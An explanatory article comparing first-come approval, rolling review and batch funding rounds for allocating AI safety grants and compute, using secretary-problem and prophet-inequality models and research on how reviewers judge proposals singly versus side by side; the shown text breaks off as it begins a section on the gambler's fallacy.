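# First-Come Approval and Batch Selection in Allocating AI Safety Funding and Compute

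## First-come approval, rolling review and funding rounds

Funders of AI safety work, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, usually have a fixed amount of money or computing time to allocate. They can approve applications as they arrive until the budget runs out, or collect applications and compare them before choosing. Philanthropies, government agencies and public computing centres all face this choice, and many use an approach somewhere in between.

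Suppose a funder has $500,000 to spend between January and December and every project costs $100,000, so it can pay for five. It will receive about twenty applications during the year, but it does not know what they will be for or when they will arrive. Twelve will meet a basic standard: the work is relevant, the applicant seems competent and the budget adds up.

Under first-come approval, the funder pays for every application that meets a fixed minimum standard, in order of arrival, until the money runs out. If the budget covers five projects and the fifth qualifying application comes in May, the programme closes in May. Applicants can get an answer within days, and reviewing is fairly easy because reviewers only check whether each project meets the standard. But a project that arrives in September gets nothing, even if the funder would have preferred it to all five it funded.

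Under rolling review, the funder also decides on each application soon after it arrives, but it may reject an eligible project to save money for later. In March, it might turn down a decent proposal in the hope of a better one, which means guessing about people who have not applied yet. A funder that is too strict reaches December with money left over and only weak proposals to fund, having already rejected better ones. One that is too lenient gets roughly the same result as it would under first-come approval.

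In a funding round, also called batch selection, the funder collects applications up to a date and chooses among them together. With a single round at the end of December, the funder compares all twenty applications and picks the five it thinks best. By then, the January applicant has waited almost a year and may have taken another job. Four rounds a year would shorten the wait, but this funder would see only about five applications at a time and could afford one or two from each batch, so it would have to guess how much money to keep for later, as it does under rolling review.

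### Four separate choices

The three procedures differ in when a funder accepts applications, when it decides on them, whether it compares them with one another, and whether it holds money back for later ones. People mix up the terms partly because the procedures differ in several of these ways at once.

| | First-come approval | Rolling review | Funding round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the funder accepts applications | Any time, until the money runs out | Any time | Up to a set date |
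| When it decides | On arrival, in order | Soon after each arrival | Together, after the date |
| Whether it compares them | No, it checks each against a minimum standard | Only with past applications and a guess about future ones | Yes, within the round |
| Whether it holds money back | No | Yes, at its discretion | Not within a round, but often between rounds |

Pure first-come approval exists, at least for small requests. EuroHPC JU, the body behind Europe's shared supercomputers, describes an example in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). It offers small firms, start-ups and new users modest allocations for AI work, lasting one to three months. Staff take requests in order of arrival and check eligibility and technical fit, with no competitive selection. The evaluation takes at most two working days. The Nevada Arts Council's *FY19 Rolling Grants Now Open* uses "rolling" in much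 the same sense, for non-competitive awards given to eligible applicants on a first-come, first-served basis while funds last.

In AI safety funding, "rolling" often means that funders accept applications at any time (open intake) but decide on them in rounds. Oliver Habryka invited "rolling applications" for *Lightcone Commons*, a donor platform he launched in 2026, but its funders decide in rounds about three months apart. An application that misses one round's cut-off date goes into the next round and gets its answer about three months later. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that mostly made small AI safety grants, worked the same way in early 2025. It set a cut-off date of 15 February and left the form open afterwards for the following round.

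AI companies that give researchers free use of their models also review requests on a fixed schedule. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program*, on the first Monday of each month Anthropic staff evaluate safety researchers' requests for API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through a programming interface. OpenAI reviews requests every three months under its *Researcher Access Program*. A scheduled review doesn't necessarily compare requests, since staff could consider each one separately and approve whatever passes. Anthropic's *AI for Science Program Rules*, which cover a separate program for scientists, do require comparison, awarding credits each month to the highest-scoring eligible entries.

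Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropy since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the reverse arrangement in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The call had a fixed closing date, 15 April 2025, but grantmakers evaluated applications as they came in. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder used to decide whom to invite to submit a full application. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced a July 2026 round that combined nearly all of these methods. The organisers guaranteed priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July, made decisions on a rolling basis until 28 July, and offered to look at late applications for as long as money remained. For late applicants, this worked much like first-come approval, although reviewers still judged merit.

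Funders outside AI vary in much the same way. For the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Fox, Chandler and colleagues studied funding without deadlines in *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (2022). They found 173 other organisations that had offered it and looked closely at the websites of 20. Some of those reviewed applications monthly and some two or three times a year. Others waited until they had a certain number, for example three to six, or reviewed requests under $250,000 as they arrived and larger ones quarterly. Some made awards until they had committed all their current funds, which is first-come approval or close to it.

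So a call's lack of a deadline reveals very little about how the funder will choose. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026), a call worth about $200 million and 400 to 600 awards, accepts proposals at any time. But the agency urges mathematicians to meet target dates so that their proposals reach the corresponding panel.

Applicants can usually find out when a funder reviews proposals, but not as easily whether it holds money back. Practice varies even within one agency. Fox and colleagues interviewed an NSF programme director who described taking care not to spend all the funds in the first few panels, and another who had told reviewers to fund good proposals as they came in instead of holding out. Both ran programmes without deadlines, but an applicant late in the year would have faced quite different odds in each. One researcher who had applied to the NSF told the interviewers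 that there was a strategy to submitting while money was still available.

### Quality, timing and diversity

A funder needs to know what it wants to achieve before it can judge which procedure is better. Three outcomes matter most for the comparison.

Quality is the total value of the projects funded from a given budget, judged by the funder's own aims. A procedure that funds five sound projects can still do badly on quality if it passes over five excellent ones. When funders decide, they have only reviewers' estimates of that value, and the results of a research grant may take years to appear, if anyone can trace them at all.

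Timing covers how long applicants wait for a decision and for usable money or machines, and whether the work can start while it is still useful. Predictability matters as well as the average wait, because an applicant who knows that an answer will come on 31 March can plan around that date, while one with a shorter but unpredictable wait may not be able to.

Diversity is the spread of funded projects across research approaches, types of applicant, institutions and places. It can conflict with funding the projects that reviewers score highest. If the year's five highest-scoring projects all pursue the same research idea, the funder might prefer to replace one with a lower-scoring project on another topic. It can make that swap deliberately only if it sees the candidates together or tracks what it has already funded, whereas under first-come approval the mix depends on who applies early.

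### The funding bar

The funding bar is the lowest expected value per unit of budget at which a funder approves a project. Value is divided by budget because projects differ in size. Suppose a funder scores value in points. A $50,000 project worth 5 points yields 10 points per $100,000, while a $200,000 project worth 12 points yields 6. The larger project does more good in total, but four projects like the smaller one would produce 20 points for the same money.

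If the funder could see the whole year's applications at once, it could rank the projects by *v*/*c*, where *v* is a project's expected value and *c* is its cost, and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The bar would be the ratio of the last project funded. This method is exact only when projects are small relative to the budget or the funder can pay for part of one. Otherwise, the money left at the end may not cover any remaining project. With twenty projects of equal cost and money for five, the bar is the fifth-best project's ratio.

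Because the budget is also fixed, money that goes to a March applicant cannot go to a September one. If the March project is worth 6 points and displaces a September project worth 9, approving it lowers the year's total by 3 points, even though the March project was good. If the best project it displaced were worth only 4 points, approving it would raise the total by 2. Whether a project deserves the money therefore depends on who else will apply, which a funder deciding in March cannot know.

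First-come approval ignores this cost. It funds every project that meets a fixed minimum standard until the money runs out, and after that it can't fund any project, however good. A funder that uses rolling review needs to adjust its bar as it spends money and as the number of applications it still expects changes. For example, the bar should rise after three expensive grants in the spring and fall if few applications arrive in the autumn. In a funding round, the funder can rank the applications and see where the bar falls, at least for that round's share of the budget. The Long-Term Future Fund returned to rounds in 2025 after a period of rolling applications, partly because its managers wanted to recalibrate their thresholds in a quickly changing giving environment. They kept a fast track for urgent requests, with a substantially higher bar.

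All of this assumes that money is scarce relative to good projects, which some people in the field now doubt. When EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it was betting that a lot of philanthropic money would soon arrive and that the field had too few organisations to use it. Someone replying to the grantmaking.ai announcement made a similar point about a shortage of great applicants. If they are right, an approval in March does little to reduce later applicants' chances, and the case for making everyone wait for a comparison is weaker. But a particular fund can be short of money even when the field is not. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million and was still trying to raise more, so until it did, its managers would have to weigh each grant against the others they could make.

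### Money and computing time

Funders can usually keep unspent money for later applicants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes the Long-Term Future Fund's plan for its remaining balance of about $3.7 million. Three quarters would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and one quarter to the new Transformative AI Fund. The managers did not expect to have to lower their bar significantly to spend the money. Government funding is a partial exception, because an agency may have to commit it before the budget year ends.

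Computing time, usually measured in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one graphics processor), cannot be stored for later. A computing centre that holds capacity back for a stronger applicant therefore leaves machines idle unless it can lend the capacity out in the meantime. This makes quick approval more attractive for computing time than for grants, especially when the centre has spare capacity. API credits fall somewhere between the two, since researchers can save them for a limited time. OpenAI's expire 12 months after award.

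### What the evidence can and cannot settle

No known trial has randomly assigned AI safety grants to first-come approval or funding rounds, so nobody can say from direct measurement how much the choice between them affects the quality of the funded work.

The closest research is on deadlines at the NSF, and it is weak. Fox and colleagues searched for studies of grant programmes with and without deadlines and found 13, of which 12 were about the NSF. Nine tried to estimate the effect of dropping deadlines by comparing figures from before and after the change. Eight of these had no comparison group, and the ninth did not show that its two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. None of the nine used statistical controls or significance tests, and Fox and colleagues rated all nine low for causal evidence. NSF staff said other factors might have affected the figures, including the pandemic,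 budget changes and government shutdowns.

A further problem, which better statistics would not fix, is that the NSF programmes removed deadlines but kept using review panels. The studies therefore compare ways of collecting proposals more than ways of choosing among them. They provide evidence on how applicants respond to a deadline and how reviewers' workload changes, but almost none on a programme that funds whatever passes review until the money runs out.

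Fox and colleagues found 20 randomised trials of deadlines outside grantmaking. Nearly all the more rigorous ones involved simple tasks with small rewards, such as completing a survey or a school assignment, which are very different from writing a research proposal. Fox and colleagues suggested that the NSF could get stronger evidence by pooling many programmes that dropped deadlines at different times and comparing them with programmes that kept theirs. In a follow-up memorandum a month later, *No-deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, Fesler and Fox (2022) still recommended a rigorous evaluation as future work.

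A randomised trial of the two procedures would be hard to run. A funder could split its budget and assign applications to one procedure or the other at random, but the procedure also affects whether and when people apply. The trial would miss that effect because all applicants would be responding to the same mixed call. Randomising whole programmes would avoid this problem, but it would take many programmes, and AI safety has few. Someone would also have to judge the results of the funded work years later, ideally alongside what became of the rejected projects.

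We have to rely on other kinds of evidence instead. Mathematics can give exact answers about choosing from a sequence of candidates, but only if we assume the funder can tell good candidates from bad ones, which real reviewers do only roughly. Experiments on judgement test whether people evaluate options differently one at a time and side by side, but mostly with options that are not research grants. Data from science funding involve real proposals and real money, but they come from fields where a few months' delay may matter less than it does in AI.

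The practice of AI safety funders is the most relevant evidence and the least controlled. EA Funds, for example, moved its Long-Term Future Fund from rolling applications back to rounds in 2025, then launched a successor fund in 2026 that promised rolling decisions again. The managers had sensible reasons both times, but those reasons concerned what each procedure ought to do, and experienced grantmakers can evidently draw opposite conclusions from them.

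## What deciding one application at a time costs in quality

A funder that decides on each application as it arrives will sometimes fund a project in March that it would have rejected in December, after seeing the rest of the year's applications. The resulting loss in quality depends mostly on whether the funder has a sensible bar for approval.

Suppose again that the funder has five grants of $100,000 and twenty applicants. Each project has a quality score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each score independent of the others. The funder knows all this in advance and, unlike real reviewers, can read each project's score correctly from its application. It wants the highest total score from its five grants.

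### Twenty applicants and five grants

If the funder pays for the first five applicants, each scores 0.5 on average and the expected total is 2.50. This is first-come approval with a minimum standard that everybody meets.

A single round in December picks the five highest scores instead. Twenty random scores divide the range from 0 to 1 into 21 gaps of equal average length, so the best project scores 20/21 on average, the second-best 19/21 and the fifth-best 16/21. The top five scores add up to 90/21 on average, or about 4.29.

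First-come approval does much better with a stricter standard. In the earlier example, twelve of the twenty applicants met the standard. If the standard here is a score of 0.4, which 60% of applicants reach, the funder almost always finds five projects, with an average score of 0.7 and a total of 3.50. A standard of 0.75 looks better still, because five of the twenty applicants would be expected to meet it, and their projects would average 0.875.

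But the number of applicants above 0.75 varies. Exactly four clear it in 19% of years, which leaves one grant unspent. Three clear it in 13% of years, two in 7%, one in 2% and none in 0.3%. On average, 0.76 grants go unspent, so the funder makes 4.24 grants, with a total quality of 4.24 × 0.875 = 3.71. Years with seven or eight strong applicants don't make up for this, because the funder can only pay for five. The best fixed bar is lower, at about 0.65. Funded projects then average only 0.825, but the funder makes 4.82 grants and total quality rises to 3.98.

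A funder can do better by moving the bar as the year goes on. The best possible moving bar gives 4.13.

| Procedure | Expected total quality | Share of the single round's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First five applicants | 2.50 | 58% |
| Fixed bar of 0.4 | 3.50 | 82% |
| Fixed bar of 0.75 | 3.71 | 87% |
| Fixed bar of 0.65 | 3.98 | 93% |
| Four quarterly rounds, budget divided in advance | 4.00 | 93% |
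| Best moving bar | 4.13 | 96% |
| One round at the end of the year | 4.29 | 100% |

The last row is 1.79 points higher than the first, and the moving bar accounts for 1.63 of those points, about nine-tenths, without making anyone wait for a comparison. So most of the loss under first-come approval comes from having no bar, or a very low one, and only the remaining 0.16 comes from deciding early. Without a bar, the funder's choices have nothing to do with quality. The funder still makes mistakes when the bar is good, but mostly about projects close to it, where the project funded and the one lost are worth nearly the same.

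Each quarterly round is assumed to have five applicants, with one grant to award in three of the quarters and two in the fourth. The best of five averages 5/6 and the second-best 4/6, so the total averages 3 × 5/6 + 9/6 = 4.00. This is worse than the moving bar, even though the funder compares applications side by side, because three of the year's best projects may arrive in the same quarter and a funder that has divided its money in advance can't pay for them all. A funder that could move money between quarters would do at least as well as with the moving bar, because it could make the same decisions.

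### Setting the moving bar

Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the total quality the funder can expect from here on, with *n* applicants to come (including the one it is looking at) and *k* grants left. If it approves a project of quality *v*, it can expect *v* + *V*(*n*−1, *k*−1). If it rejects the project, it can expect *V*(*n*−1, *k*). It should therefore approve the project if

*v* > *V*(*n*−1, *k*) − *V*(*n*−1, *k*−1).

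The right-hand side is the moving bar. It is the difference that one more grant would make to the rest of the year.

To find the numbers, start at the end of the year and work backwards. With one applicant and one grant left the bar is 0, and *V*(1, 1) is 0.5. With two applicants and one grant, the bar for the first is 0.5. Half the time the first applicant clears it and averages 0.75, and otherwise the funder takes the second, who averages 0.5. So *V*(2, 1) is 0.625. In general, an extra applicant facing a bar *b* clears it with probability 1 − *b* and beats it by (1 − *b*)/2 on average, which gives

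*V*(*n*, *k*) = *V*(*n*−1, *k*) + (1 − *b*)²/2.

Repeating this step gives *V*(19, 5) = 4.09 and *V*(19, 4) = 3.37, so the bar for the first of the twenty applicants is 0.72. One more step gives *V*(20, 5) = 4.13, the figure in the table. *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (Bray, 2019) analyses this model for any number of applicants and places.

The bar then depends on the funder's earlier decisions. If the funder approves the first project, the second applicant faces a bar of 0.76, and otherwise 0.71. If the funder rejects the first ten applicants, the bar falls to 0.50. If it instead has only one grant left after ten applications, the bar is 0.85. The last applicant of the year faces no bar if a grant is left.

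Grantmakers may not need to compute this table. Kong and Murthy (2026) studied a simpler rule in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*. With *j* grants and *t* applicants left, the funder approves the current project if it belongs in the top *j*/*t* of projects the funder expects to see. With five grants and twenty applicants left, the project must be in the top quarter. If it is approved, the next must be in the top 4/19. In the example, this rule yields 4.12, almost as much as the best possible rule.

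A bigger programme loses even less. With 200 applicants and 50 grants, the expected total from a single round is 43.7. The simple rule falls short of that by 0.37, or under 1%, and a fixed bar of 0.75 falls short by about 2.

Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 may understate how much research projects differ, since a few could be worth many times the typical one. Suppose instead that the lowest possible score is 1 and the chance of a project scoring above *x* is 1/*x*². The average is then 2, but one project in a hundred scores above 10. First-come approval of five applicants without a bar now gives an expected total of 10.0, the best moving bar gives 18.7, and a round gives 19.6. The moving bar still gets 95% of what the round does, while approving the first five gets about half.

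Kong and Murthy looked for the worst case among these heavy-tailed distributions as the number of applicants grows. The best moving bar gets at least 92% of the round's value with five grants and at least 78% with one. For their simple rule, the minimums are 83% and 50%. A funder that makes very few grants and expects most of its impact to come from one or two of them therefore has more to gain both from calculating the bar properly and from running a round.

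### What the theorems assume

Mathematicians have studied this kind of choice for decades, and their guarantees range from 37% to nearly 100%. The guarantees differ mainly because mathematicians make different assumptions about what the chooser knows and compare the result with different benchmarks.

In the secretary problem, an employer wants to hire the single best of *n* candidates, who arrive in random order, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer knows *n* but has no idea how good candidates tend to be, so all it can do is rank each one against those it has already seen. Its best strategy is to reject the first 37% or so (a fraction 1/*e*) and then hire the first candidate who beats all of them. Gupta and Singla (2020), in *Random-Order Models*, show why. Say the employer rejects the first *m* candidates. The best one is equally likely to be in any position. If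 they are in some later position *t*, the employer reaches them only if the best of the previous *t* − 1 was among the first *m*, which has probability *m*/(*t* − 1). Adding up these chances gives

(*m*/*n*) × (1/*m* + 1/(*m*+1) + … + 1/(*n*−1)),

which is largest when *m* is about *n*/*e*. The chance of hiring the best candidate is then also about 1/*e*, or 37%. With twenty candidates, the employer should reject seven and succeeds 38% of the time.

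The secretary problem makes rolling review look worse than it is, because it treats hiring the second-best candidate as a complete failure and assumes the employer has never seen a candidate before. With one grant, twenty applicants and the 0-to-1 scores above, a funder using the best moving bar would get a project worth 0.92 on average, compared with 0.95 for the best of the twenty.

Kleinberg's *A multiple-choice secretary algorithm with applications to online auctions* (2005) allows *k* choices instead of one. The candidates still come in random order and can have any values, but the aim is now a high total, measured against the total of the *k* best. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) describes Kleinberg's method. It splits the sequence roughly in half and repeats the same procedure on the first half, with up to half the choices.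 In the second half, it accepts only candidates better than the (*k*/2)th-best from the first. The share of value lost shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so a funder with four times as many grants loses about half as large a share. No method can improve on that rate in general. The result leaves the constant open, so it can't be used to calculate the percentage lost with five grants.

Prophet inequalities instead assume that the chooser knows the distribution each value will come from. The distributions can differ between applicants, and the order need not be random. The chooser is compared with a "prophet" who sees every value before choosing, much as a funder does in a round. With one choice, the chooser can always get at least half of the prophet's expected value, and *Prophet Secretary* (2017) notes that no method can guarantee more. Suppose the first project is certainly worth 1, and the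 second is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A funder deciding one at a time has an expected value of 1 whichever it picks. The prophet takes the second project when it succeeds and the first when it doesn't, for an expected value of 1.99.

According to *Residual Prophet Inequalities* (2025), a single fixed bar is enough for the guarantee of one half. For values between 0 and 1, *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (2026) also recovers Hill and Kertz's 1981 result that the prophet's lead on one choice is at most 0.25. The guarantee improves with more grants, and *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2021) raised it to 74% for five choices. These figures are worst-case bounds. A funder can expect to do much better when all applicants come from the same distribution, as in the twenty-applicant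 example.

The result closest to a funder's situation is in Arlotto and Gurvich's *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2017). They assumed that the chooser knows how many candidates will come and that the candidates' values are independent draws from one known distribution with a finite number of levels, such as a reviewer's grades. They compared using the best moving bar to accept candidates one at a time with waiting for all the candidates and picking the best, as a round does. The expected gap in total value stays below a fixed number however many candidates and places there are, so the loss per grant becomes negligible in a large programme.

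Their rule depends only on the number of grants left divided by the number of applicants left. Suppose 10% of projects are excellent, 20% good and 70% fair. The funder always funds excellent projects, and it funds good ones as long as the ratio is at least 20%, halfway between the 10% of projects that are excellent and the 30% that are good or better. If a run of good projects pushes the ratio below 20%, the funder funds only excellent ones until the ratio recovers. Arlotto and Gurvich also showed that if the funder instead fixes all its bars in advance, even bars that vary over the year, the loss generally grows with the square root of the number of applicants. Such funders tend to be too generous and run out of money too soon.

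The fixed number depends on the rarest grade and can be large if that grade hardly ever comes up. Bray's explanation is that with a few common grades, a funder can make up for a mistake because another project just like the one it rejected will soon come along. When quality varies continuously, no two projects are alike and mistakes are permanent, so the loss keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of applicants. With *n* applicants, the chance of a mistake on any one of them is roughly 1/√*n*, and so is the quality lost to it, so the expected loss per applicant is about 1/*n*. For the 0-to-1 scores, Bray proved that the total loss is below ln(*n* + 1)/8. For twenty applicants, that limit is 0.38 and the actual loss is 0.16.

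### When the funder doesn't know what is coming

All the good results for moving bars assume that the funder knows roughly what applications to expect. A new programme doesn't know this, and in AI safety the mix of applications can change within a year.

One remedy is to learn the bar from early applications. Gupta and Singla describe a method that rejects a first batch outright and uses it to set a bar. The method recalculates the bar each time the number of applications doubles, and is deliberately strict at first because the early estimates are unreliable. With many grants, it loses only a small share of the value. With five grants it makes little sense, because rejecting even the first five of twenty applicants would, on average, lose 1.25 of the year's best five. A funder in that position is better off using past applications, its own or another funder's. For a single choice, one past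 example from each applicant's distribution is enough to restore the guarantee of one half, with the best of those examples as the bar. A funder with no history could instead hold one round and take its bar from that.

Surges in applications cause a different problem, because the secretary results hold only when arrivals come in random order. Gupta and Singla give the example of a sequence in which each value is vastly larger than the one before, until all the rest are worthless. The chooser should take the last big one but can't know which that is, so it can do no better than guess. Applications won't follow such an extreme pattern, but they do bunch together, for instance when a fellowship ends and its fellows all look for funding. *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* (2019) examines a case in between, where only some of the arrivals depart from random order.

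To see how much a surge might lower quality, suppose that the first ten of the twenty applicants all score below 0.5 and the last ten all score above it. First-come approval without a bar gets 1.25, and a round gets 4.32. A funder that uses the moving bar, and wrongly believes that good and bad applications are evenly mixed, gets 3.99. It correctly rejects the first ten, but its bar has dropped to 0.50 by the time the strong applicants arrive, so it accepts the first of them. It falls 0.33 short of the round, about twice the earlier gap. If the strong half had come first, even the funder without a bar would have got 3.75. So first-come approval without a bar depends heavily on when good applicants apply, and a moving bar greatly reduces that dependence.

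The funder may also be wrong about the number of applicants. If it expects twenty and follows the simple top-*j*/*t* rule, but only ten apply before the programme closes, then on average it has made 2.5 grants worth 2.17 in total and still has half its money. A round would have funded the best five of the ten, worth 3.64. The funder can avoid much of this loss if it notices by April that few people are applying and lowers its bar. Uncertainty about the budget causes the same problem. If a donor doubles the money in October, the bar for the first applicant should have been 0.50 rather than 0.72, and some of the spring's rejections were mistakes. A funder that holds one round at the end of the year knows both the number of applicants and the budget when it chooses.

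### Grants of unequal size

The analysis so far assumes that every grant costs the same. When costs differ, the funder faces the online knapsack problem. Projects with different costs and values arrive one at a time, and the funder must get as much value as it can from a fixed budget without seeing what comes next. Setting a minimum value per dollar, the natural approach, can produce a poor set of grants even when each decision looks sensible.

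Suppose the funder has $500,000 and a bar of 7 points per $100,000. In the spring it receives five proposals for $50,000, each worth 4 points. That is 8 points per $100,000, so it approves all five. In October a research group asks for $400,000 for a project worth 40 points, or 10 per $100,000. The funder has only $250,000 left, so it lowers its bar and spends the rest on projects worth 6 points per $100,000, for a total of 35 points that year. If it had compared all the proposals in a single round, it would have funded the large project and two of the small ones, for a total of 48 points.

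The loss began with the third small award. After two, the funder still had $400,000, enough to pay for the large project. The third added 4 points but left too little money for the large project, which was worth much more. If the research group could have started with $250,000, at the same value per dollar, the total would have been 45, so most of the loss occurred because the large project could not be partly funded.

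The theoretical guarantees are correspondingly weak. *A Knapsack Secretary Problem with Applications* points out that no useful guarantee exists if projects can arrive in any order, so it assumes random order. For years, no one knew whether a funder could still match the secretary problem's 37% guarantee. Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* that it can't, and *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion. Balkanski and colleagues' upper limit is only just below 37%, but the best method they found guarantees about 18%, up from 15%.

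Their proof uses an extreme version of the example above. Most projects are tiny, but there may be a few that would each take the whole budget and are worth far more than all the tiny ones together. The funder doesn't know whether any large project will come. If it waits for one and none comes, it ends the year having funded almost nothing. If it makes even one tiny grant, it can no longer afford a large project.

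Jiang and colleagues found a guarantee of 32% when the funder knows the distributions in advance, compared with 50% for a single choice and 74% for five of equal cost. Their solution suggests that when all grants cost the same, the funder should try to keep a little money available at all times. When costs vary a lot, it should aim to have its budget either fully used or largely untouched, because a half-spent budget is too small for large projects. With several separate budgets, this would mean making small grants from one that is already partly spent and leaving another intact.

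These are also worst cases, and they matter most when one project could take a large part of the budget. If the largest request is small relative to the total, Gupta and Singla show that setting a price per unit of budget and updating it as applications come in gets close to the best possible result. A fund with $40 million that makes grants of up to $1 million can mostly ignore the problem, unlike a $1 million fund that expects a $400,000 application.

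### Budgets that can stretch

The calculations so far treat the budget as a hard limit, but some funders have flexible budgets. When Open Philanthropy opened its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months but had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

If the funder can find more money for a better project that comes later, or save what it doesn't spend for equally good uses, an early grant doesn't displace any other project. The funder can then ignore the other applicants and compare each application with a stable bar, the value of the money in its next-best use. A round using the same bar would fund the same projects, but later.

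In the twenty-applicant example, a funder with a flexible budget who approved everyone above a bar of 0.75 would make five grants a year on average, with an expected total of 20 × 0.25 × 0.875 = 4.375. This exceeds the 4.29 expected from the round because the funder's spending varies with the number of strong applicants each year. Arlotto and Gurvich derive an upper bound in a similar way. They replace the random number of candidates at each grade with its average, which gives a total that is never below the expected total of a round with a fixed number of places.

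The budget has to stretch quite far for this to work. With twenty applicants, the number above the bar typically differs from five by about two. The funder would need to make at least six grants in 38% of years and at least eight in 10%, which is a lot for a fund with $500,000. A philanthropy that runs ten such programmes could cover the extra grants more easily, since one programme would often have many applicants above the bar in a year when another had few.

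Even a funder that can't find extra money gets most of the benefit if it can carry unspent money forward. Suppose each unspent grant will buy a project worth 0.75 next year. The fixed bar of 0.75, which scored 3.71 when leftover money was worthless, now scores 4.28. A round that also saved its money instead of funding anything below 0.75 would score 4.34, so the gap between them falls from 0.57 to 0.06. The remaining gap comes from years with more than five strong applicants, when a funder using the fixed bar supports the first five above it instead of the best five. This gap would be larger under the heavy-tailed scores, because projects above the bar would differ much more.

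Extra money also solves the problem of unequal sizes. In the knapsack example, a funder that could raise another $150,000 in October would keep its five small grants and fund the large project too, for 60 points.

But a funder with a flexible budget still has to decide where to put the bar. *Online Knapsack Problem under Expected Capacity Constraint* (2017) considers a budget that only has to hold on average. If projects can arrive in any order and the chooser knows nothing about them beforehand, the best guarantee is still only 1/*n* of the ideal value. The funder needs a good estimate of what its money could do elsewhere, and the estimate has to stay roughly right as it spends. If heavy spending in the spring forces it to raise the bar in the autumn, its budget is in effect fixed, at a higher amount than it announced. A stable bar also works only if each project's value doesn't depend on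 which others get funded. Two overlapping proposals could both clear it when the funder would want only one.

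## How reviewers judge proposals singly and side by side

The calculations so far assume that the funder can judge each project's quality correctly from its application. Real reviewers make errors, and reducing those errors can be worth more than waiting to see every application.

In a variant of the example with twenty applicants and five grants, review scores still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a project that scores 0.2 higher than another is only 0.1 better on average. This halves the funder's gain from choosing carefully. A single round at the end of the year yields 3.39 instead of 4.29, and its lead over the best moving bar shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08. If reading proposals side by side made reviewers more accurate, so that a 0.2 difference in score meant a 0.12 difference in quality, the round would yield 3.57. That extra 0.18 is more than twice the 0.08 the funder gains from seeing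 the whole year's applications before it decides. The figures are invented, but they show why a funder choosing between the procedures needs to know whether comparison improves judgement.

### Remembered and visible standards

A reviewer who scores one proposal alone has to measure it against a remembered standard, such as proposals from earlier years or a written description of what a 7 means. A second proposal allows a direct comparison, which helps most with features that are hard to judge in isolation. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) recounts an experiment in which people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered more for a small portion overflowing a tiny container than for a large portion in a huge, underfilled one. People who saw both offered more for the large portion. An overflowing container is easy to notice, but the amount of ice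 cream is harder to judge without a comparison. Similarly, reviewers who score proposals singly might favor a tidy plan to answer a minor question over an ambitious project with loose ends.

Reviewers also differ in the standards they remember. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked its 2016 reviewers to give a score of 3 or better to the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave such a score, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Even identical scores can reflect different opinions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) gives the example of two papers that both score 6, one sound but incremental and the other potentially transformative but poorly executed. Organisers who have enough of a reviewer's past scores can try to correct for habitual strictness. But this doesn't make scores comparable across research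 areas, and Goldberg, Fanti and Shah note in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) that statistical models of reviewer error have performed poorly in real use.

Bohnet and colleagues tested separate and joint evaluation in a laboratory experiment published in *Management Science* in 2016. In the experiment, 554 American college students played employers. Other students, the workers, had already done two rounds of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid. Each employer chose one worker and earned $1 for every correct answer that worker had given in the second round. Employers knew the worker's gender and first-round score, and that the average first-round score was 10.

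In separate evaluation, an employer saw one worker, who had scored 9 or 10, and could accept that worker or take a random one from the pool. In joint evaluation, the employer saw a man and a woman, one with a 9 and the other with a 10, and could choose either of them or a random worker. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not.

About 51% of employers chose the below-average worker in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation. In the adding task, 65% of those who saw only a man who scored 9 accepted him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman who scored 10 accepted her. When employers saw the two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man.

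The gap between 51% and 8% slightly exaggerates the benefit of comparison. An employer choosing blindly would pick a given worker half the time in separate evaluation and a third of the time in joint evaluation, which offered three options. Still, 8% is far below a third, while 51% is about what blind choice would produce, even though employers in separate evaluation knew the average and could see that a 9 was below it.

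The direction of this result probably carries over to grants better than its size. The employers had a number for each candidate that predicted performance, so when they saw two candidates together, they could easily tell whose was higher. Proposals have no such number, and a reviewer may find it hard to compare a policy project with an experiment on language models. The hiring experiment is most relevant to close calls, where a reviewer may rely on an applicant's university or reputation. In a smaller follow-up, employers saw the second-round score itself, and the preference for the stereotypical gender disappeared. This suggests that employers had used gender to make up for missing information. Grant reviewers always lack some information, because nobody can tell them how a project will turn out.

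### How one decision affects the next

When people judge cases one at a time, their last decision also tends to affect the next one. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) looked for this effect in three professions. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that one outcome makes the opposite more likely next, as when someone expects tails because a coin has just landed heads.

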